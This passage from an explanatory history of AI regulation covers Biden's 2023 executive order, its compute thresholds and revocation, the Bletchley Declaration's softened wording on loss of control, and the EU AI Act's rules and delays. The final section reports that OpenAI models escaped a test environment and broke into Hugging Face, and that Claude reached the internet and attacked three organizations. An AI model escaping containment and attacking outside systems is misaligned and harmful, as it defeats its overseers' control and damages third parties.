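The expectation that CNAS attributed to the Times was mostly wrong about the order, which contained no new export controls on chips or models. The closest provision directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would also have to verify their customers' identities. These rules would address the cloud computing gap Fist had mentioned, but they were a small part of the order. On models with public weights, Biden asked only for a consultation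 and a report. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he described chip restrictions as something his administration had already imposed.

### How far the order was a regulation

The Times headlined its article on the October executive order "Biden to Issue First Regulations on Artificial Intelligence Systems." The headline focused on Biden, as the July headline had, whereas the May headline had focused on Altman. Neither the July nor the October headline mentioned a danger.

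The word "regulations" is accurate for the order's reporting duty but too strong for most of the rest. Scientific American called that duty a first, limited step toward mandatory transparency. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government. Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who favors AI regulation, did not see the order as much of a regulation in itself, but she welcomed it as a "big lead-in to regulation" because it would collect so much information.

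Klare (2023), in *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety*, explained the order's biggest limit, which was that a bad report gave officials no power to keep a deeply flawed model off the market. He also noted that companies did not have to follow the new testing standards. He thought bad results might still put off large customers such as the Defense Department, giving developers a reason to take safety more seriously. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, expected the government's own purchasing to have a similar effect.

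Biden described the order as stronger than it was. At the signing, he said it would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used", and that they would share independent test results. The order required companies to report the results of relevant red-teaming, but they did not have to prove to anyone that a system was safe before releasing it. A headline writer relying on Biden's description would have had good reason to write "regulations".

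### The compute threshold

Officials could not easily tell in advance which models would be dangerous, so the order used a compute threshold. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, the reporting requirement covered any model that took more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

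The order also set a threshold for computing clusters, at a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that speed would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in one million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because computers rarely reach their theoretical speed.

Such a rule is appealing because a developer can estimate the number before training begins, while dangerous abilities may only show up in tests afterwards. But a fixed number goes out of date as training becomes more efficient, as Altman had told the senators. The order required the Commerce Department to update its criteria regularly.

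Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If Biden's order had still been in force with its original threshold, none of those models would have triggered the reporting duty by its computation alone.

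*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more. Even so, a rule that covers only the largest models misses others that are nearly as large.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion about policy. He said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models and that regulators should also look at what models can do, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more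 efficiently than they do. Competitors keep their figures secret, so outsiders can't check that comparison.

### Revocation and the state of federal law

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. Three days later he signed his own order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI (Federal Register, 2025). Experts had warned Scientific American in 2023 that executive orders are easy to reverse. The revocation did not undo the July commitments, which were unenforceable.

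Trump signed another order in December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It opens with the argument that American leadership in AI will promote national security and "dominance across many domains". In 2026, though, the administration returned to checking models before release because of concern about cyberattacks. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

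That order relies on cooperation, encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models for 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had called for 90 days. Classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities determine whether it qualifies, as Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains, and the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold.

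This avoids the main weakness of the compute threshold, because an efficiently trained model can still qualify. It also offers officials the model itself, whereas Biden's order entitled them only to information about it. But developers can decline, while Biden's order legally required them to report. The focus is also narrower, on catastrophic misuse through cyberattacks.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law regulating frontier models, though bills to do so were pending. The federal government therefore still depended on voluntary cooperation for early access to these models, as it had in July 2023, while states such as California had passed binding rules.

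## The Bletchley summit and the EU AI Act, November and December 2023

Two days after Biden signed his executive order, the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and other codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 people attended from governments, companies, universities and civil society groups. Chambers (2023) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI among the companies that sent executives. The summit focused mainly on frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

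On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They included the United States and China, as well as countries with no frontier AI company, such as Chile, Kenya and Rwanda. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

### What the governments agreed to

The official text is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It begins with the benefits of AI, then discusses existing harms, including bias, loss of privacy and deceptive content, which the governments called "critically important". It turns last to frontier models. The governments worried that people would deliberately misuse these systems and that the systems would not do what people intend, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

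The declaration therefore touched on all three kinds of risk, but it did not use the word "extinction". It also set no licensing requirement, compute threshold, penalty or duty to test. The governments resolved to cooperate on research and policy, and encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities. Each country could classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. That flexibility probably helped the United States and China accept the same text, but it also let governments honor the declaration without passing a law.

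An earlier draft was blunter. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, quoted a version dated October 16 that British officials had sent to the participants. Some of its wording changed before November:

| Subject | Draft of October 16 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
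| Source of the harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Capabilities that developers must watch | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |

The change about control matters most. The draft plainly described an AI system that seeks influence, which is central to many arguments for extinction risk, while the final phrase could refer to anything from an ordinary malfunction to a takeover. The draft also called misuse and loss of control the most significant risks at the frontier, but the final text says only that "substantial risks may arise" from them. Governments softened much of the surrounding language during two weeks of negotiation, but they kept the word "catastrophic".

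### "Catastrophic" in the Times headline

The Times headline, "Global Leaders Warn A.I. Could Cause 'Catastrophic' Harm", led with the most severe outcome in the declaration. The paper's earlier headlines on the hearing, the company commitments and the executive order had mentioned no danger.

The headline is accurate. The governments used the word "catastrophic", which the headline puts in quotation marks, and "could" preserves their uncertainty. But the word appears only once in the declaration, in a sentence about the most capable models. That sentence covers harm that is "either deliberate or unintentional", so a reader of the headline cannot tell whether the leaders feared terrorists using an AI model or a model that nobody controls. The headline also leaves out the present harms, the benefits, and how little the governments had promised to do.

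Other outlets and officials framed the declaration differently. *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) ran in Reuters under the headline "Britain publishes 'Bletchley Declaration' on AI safety", which is duller but names the host. The UK government's press release (2023) emphasized a shared understanding of "opportunities and risks". "Global leaders" fairly describes the signatories but doesn't show how much one of them, Sunak, had wanted the warning. Milligan and Deutsch had reported two weeks earlier that he was pushing other countries to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm".

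### Testing, and the proposals that had to wait

On the summit's second day, several governments and companies agreed that governments would help test the next generation of frontier models before release. This was the summit's most concrete result. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the companies would support independent evaluation of their models. This was another voluntary commitment. The seven developers that published safety policies for the summit were the same seven that had made promises to the White House in July.

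Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute to test models and commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement in May, to lead an international report on the science.

Some participants argued that AI already threatened democracy, human rights and equality, and that governments should treat current harms as urgently as frontier risks. Others replied that working on one did not rule out working on the other. That is true in principle, and the new institute's remit did include bias and misinformation. But three of the organizers' five official objectives referred to frontier AI, and none mentioned discrimination or jobs.

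Other participants thought the summit's measures were too weak. According to the UK government's summary, several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Some wanted developers to prove that certain models were safe before release, which Biden had wrongly said his order would require. Another proposal was for governments to start testing models during training. The participants put off all these proposals to later summits in South Korea and France.

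### The later summits and the retreat from "safety"

The Seoul summit in 2024 kept the focus on safety, but the Paris summit in February 2025, which the French called the AI Action Summit, focused mainly on economic opportunity. Participants showed little interest in the stricter ideas from Bletchley. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, and US Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety".

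*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the same change elsewhere. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and took on the new task of guarding against foreign regulation of American technology. The 2025 statement on AI from the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, did not contain the word "safety".

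Kraus attributes much of this to the Trump administration, which wanted to beat China and tended to take "AI safety" to mean left-wing social policy. Industry lobbying and AI's commercial success also contributed. Trump cannot be the whole explanation, because France had begun planning its summit before his election. In late 2023, France had also joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose AI, around the time all three signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned about these models.

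The vocabulary changed more than the practice. Kraus notes that several of the institutes were still testing models together in 2025 and that work on the international science report continued. In 2026 the Trump administration itself resumed testing models before release.

### What the EU negotiators agreed

Unlike the declaration, the AI Act had to set requirements for companies. Just before midnight on December 8, negotiators for the European Parliament and the 27 member governments reached a provisional deal. They had talked for more than 33 hours that week, and some dozed off in the hall, according to *European regulators agree to landmark regulation of AI tools like ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023).

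The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had written the first draft in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It sorted AI by what people use it for, the approach that IBM's Christina Montgomery later recommended to the US Senate. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable:** The law bans these uses. The deal covered social scoring (rating people by their behavior), emotion recognition at work, systems that exploit vulnerable people, and sorting people by race or sexual orientation from their faces or other biometric data.
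- **High:** Providers of AI for purposes such as hiring, scoring exams or running critical infrastructure have to find and reduce foreseeable risks, manage their data properly and keep logs.
- **Limited:** People must be able to know that they are dealing with AI.
- **Minimal:** The law adds no duties.

General-purpose AI did not fit this scheme because the same model can serve thousands of purposes, so the negotiators gave it separate rules. Most developers have to document their models, respect copyright law and summarize their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" also have to evaluate the models, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers. Under the final text, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

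Police use of face recognition was the hardest subject. Parliament wanted to ban live scanning of faces in public, but the governments won exemptions for serious crimes such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. Fines ranged from €7.5 million or 1.5 percent of global turnover to €35 million or 7 percent, according to the European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

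### "Landmark" and "existential"

The Times headlined the deal "E.U. Agrees on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Rules". The headline doesn't mention danger, and its one judgment, "landmark", was also the negotiators' own. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, called the law a "landmark proposal" in its press release *Artificial intelligence act* (2023). The headline of Deutsch's Bloomberg article also used the word.

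In November the Times put quotation marks around the officials' word "catastrophic", but in December it used "landmark" for the EU AI Act without quotation marks. It thus attributed the alarm to the officials and stated the law's importance as fact. Most people would have agreed that the law was important, though its critics doubted that it was good.

The Associated Press wrote in the first sentence of its report, published by Michigan Public as *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* (2023), that AI had "spurred warnings of existential dangers to humanity". The headline on that report doesn't mention danger either, so the contrast is between a Times headline and an AP opening sentence, and it does not show that the Times article left out extinction.

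The AP's opening also describes the technology better than it describes the negotiations. The report later calls face recognition the thorniest topic, and the rights groups it cites were worried about police powers, migrants and loopholes. Extinction risk was among the public's concerns around the law, but the AP does not report that any negotiators argued about it.

### Why a law about uses attracts different arguments

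When a law regulates a particular use of AI, people can usually say who might be harmed and how. A hiring system may reject a qualified applicant, and a camera may identify someone at a protest. Evidence from similar cases often exists, so people argue instead about exemptions, costs and rights. The European Commission still justifies the AI Act by saying it is hard to find out whether a system has treated someone unfairly in a hiring or benefits decision. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen praised the deal for "focusing regulation on identifiable risks" in *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

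A summit on frontier models has to begin with what a model might be able to do, often before anyone has decided what to use it for. Everyone is a possible victim, and much of the evidence concerns systems that do not exist yet, so the discussion naturally turns to catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

The difference in legal force also matters. The declaration committed its signatories to almost nothing, so they could easily agree to a frightening word. The AI Act exposed companies to large fines, which gave lobbyists a reason to fight over every definition.

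The rules for general-purpose AI brought some of the summit's concerns into the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems by their risks but general-purpose models by their capabilities. The AP also connected the deal's rules for these models with cyberattacks and bioweapons.

### Critics of the deal

Companies and rights groups both disliked the result. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank that large technology companies help fund, said lawmakers should have waited until they understood what they were regulating. The CCIA, a lobby group for Google, Meta and others, predicted an exodus of European AI companies. *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (Meyer, 2023) contrasted this prediction with the view of Jeannette Gorzala, who represented European AI entrepreneurs and expected the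 provisions for small companies to strengthen start-ups.

Fear for European companies had already shaped the negotiations. Cédric O, a former French minister and co-founder of the French start-up Mistral, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". France had proposed extending the law to general-purpose AI but turned against the idea about 18 months later.

The consumer organization BEUC complained that the deal allowed emotion recognition outside the workplace and left virtual assistants almost unregulated. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objected that the EU was legalizing live face recognition in public for the first time. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, had said in a statement just after the talks that the deal balanced police needs against citizens' rights and that "we do not want any mass surveillance in Europe". The campaigners still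 worried about how police would use the exemptions.

Two months later, Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) found further weaknesses in the final text. A company can decide for itself that its system performs only a "preparatory task" and so avoid the high-risk rules, though it must register that decision. Developers of ordinary general-purpose models do not have to reduce any risks. The analysis also criticized the compute threshold, which would probably have covered fewer than five models at the time.

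That last criticism has weakened as training runs have grown. The EU's threshold could still cover the 2026 Anthropic models that would have fallen below Biden's.

### Delays to the high-risk rules

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its parts take effect in stages:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original banned uses |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI |
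| August 2, 2026 | Most remaining rules, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose AI |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on tools that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate |

The last three dates come from an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament approved the amendment in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The dates were delayed partly because Europe's standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. The bodies had published one of those standards by October 2026.

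In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the law too demanding and the amendment mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to delay. People who want more protection have a different reason to be disappointed, because the rules on hiring will start more than a year after officials gained the power to enforce the rules for the most capable models. The Commission itself had used hiring as an example of why Europe needed the law.

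### The first test of enforcement

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. The Commission's AI Office received its enforcement powers on August 2. According to Euronews and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both formal requests for information.

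The AI Act exempts research and testing, so the dispute is over whether it applies at all. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law clearly does not cover those activities. An unnamed Commission official replied that it does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and pointed out that Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Both comments appear in the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026).

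The Commission could also treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. They said formal investigations might open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has not found either company in breach. If it does, it can fine that company up to 3 percent of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
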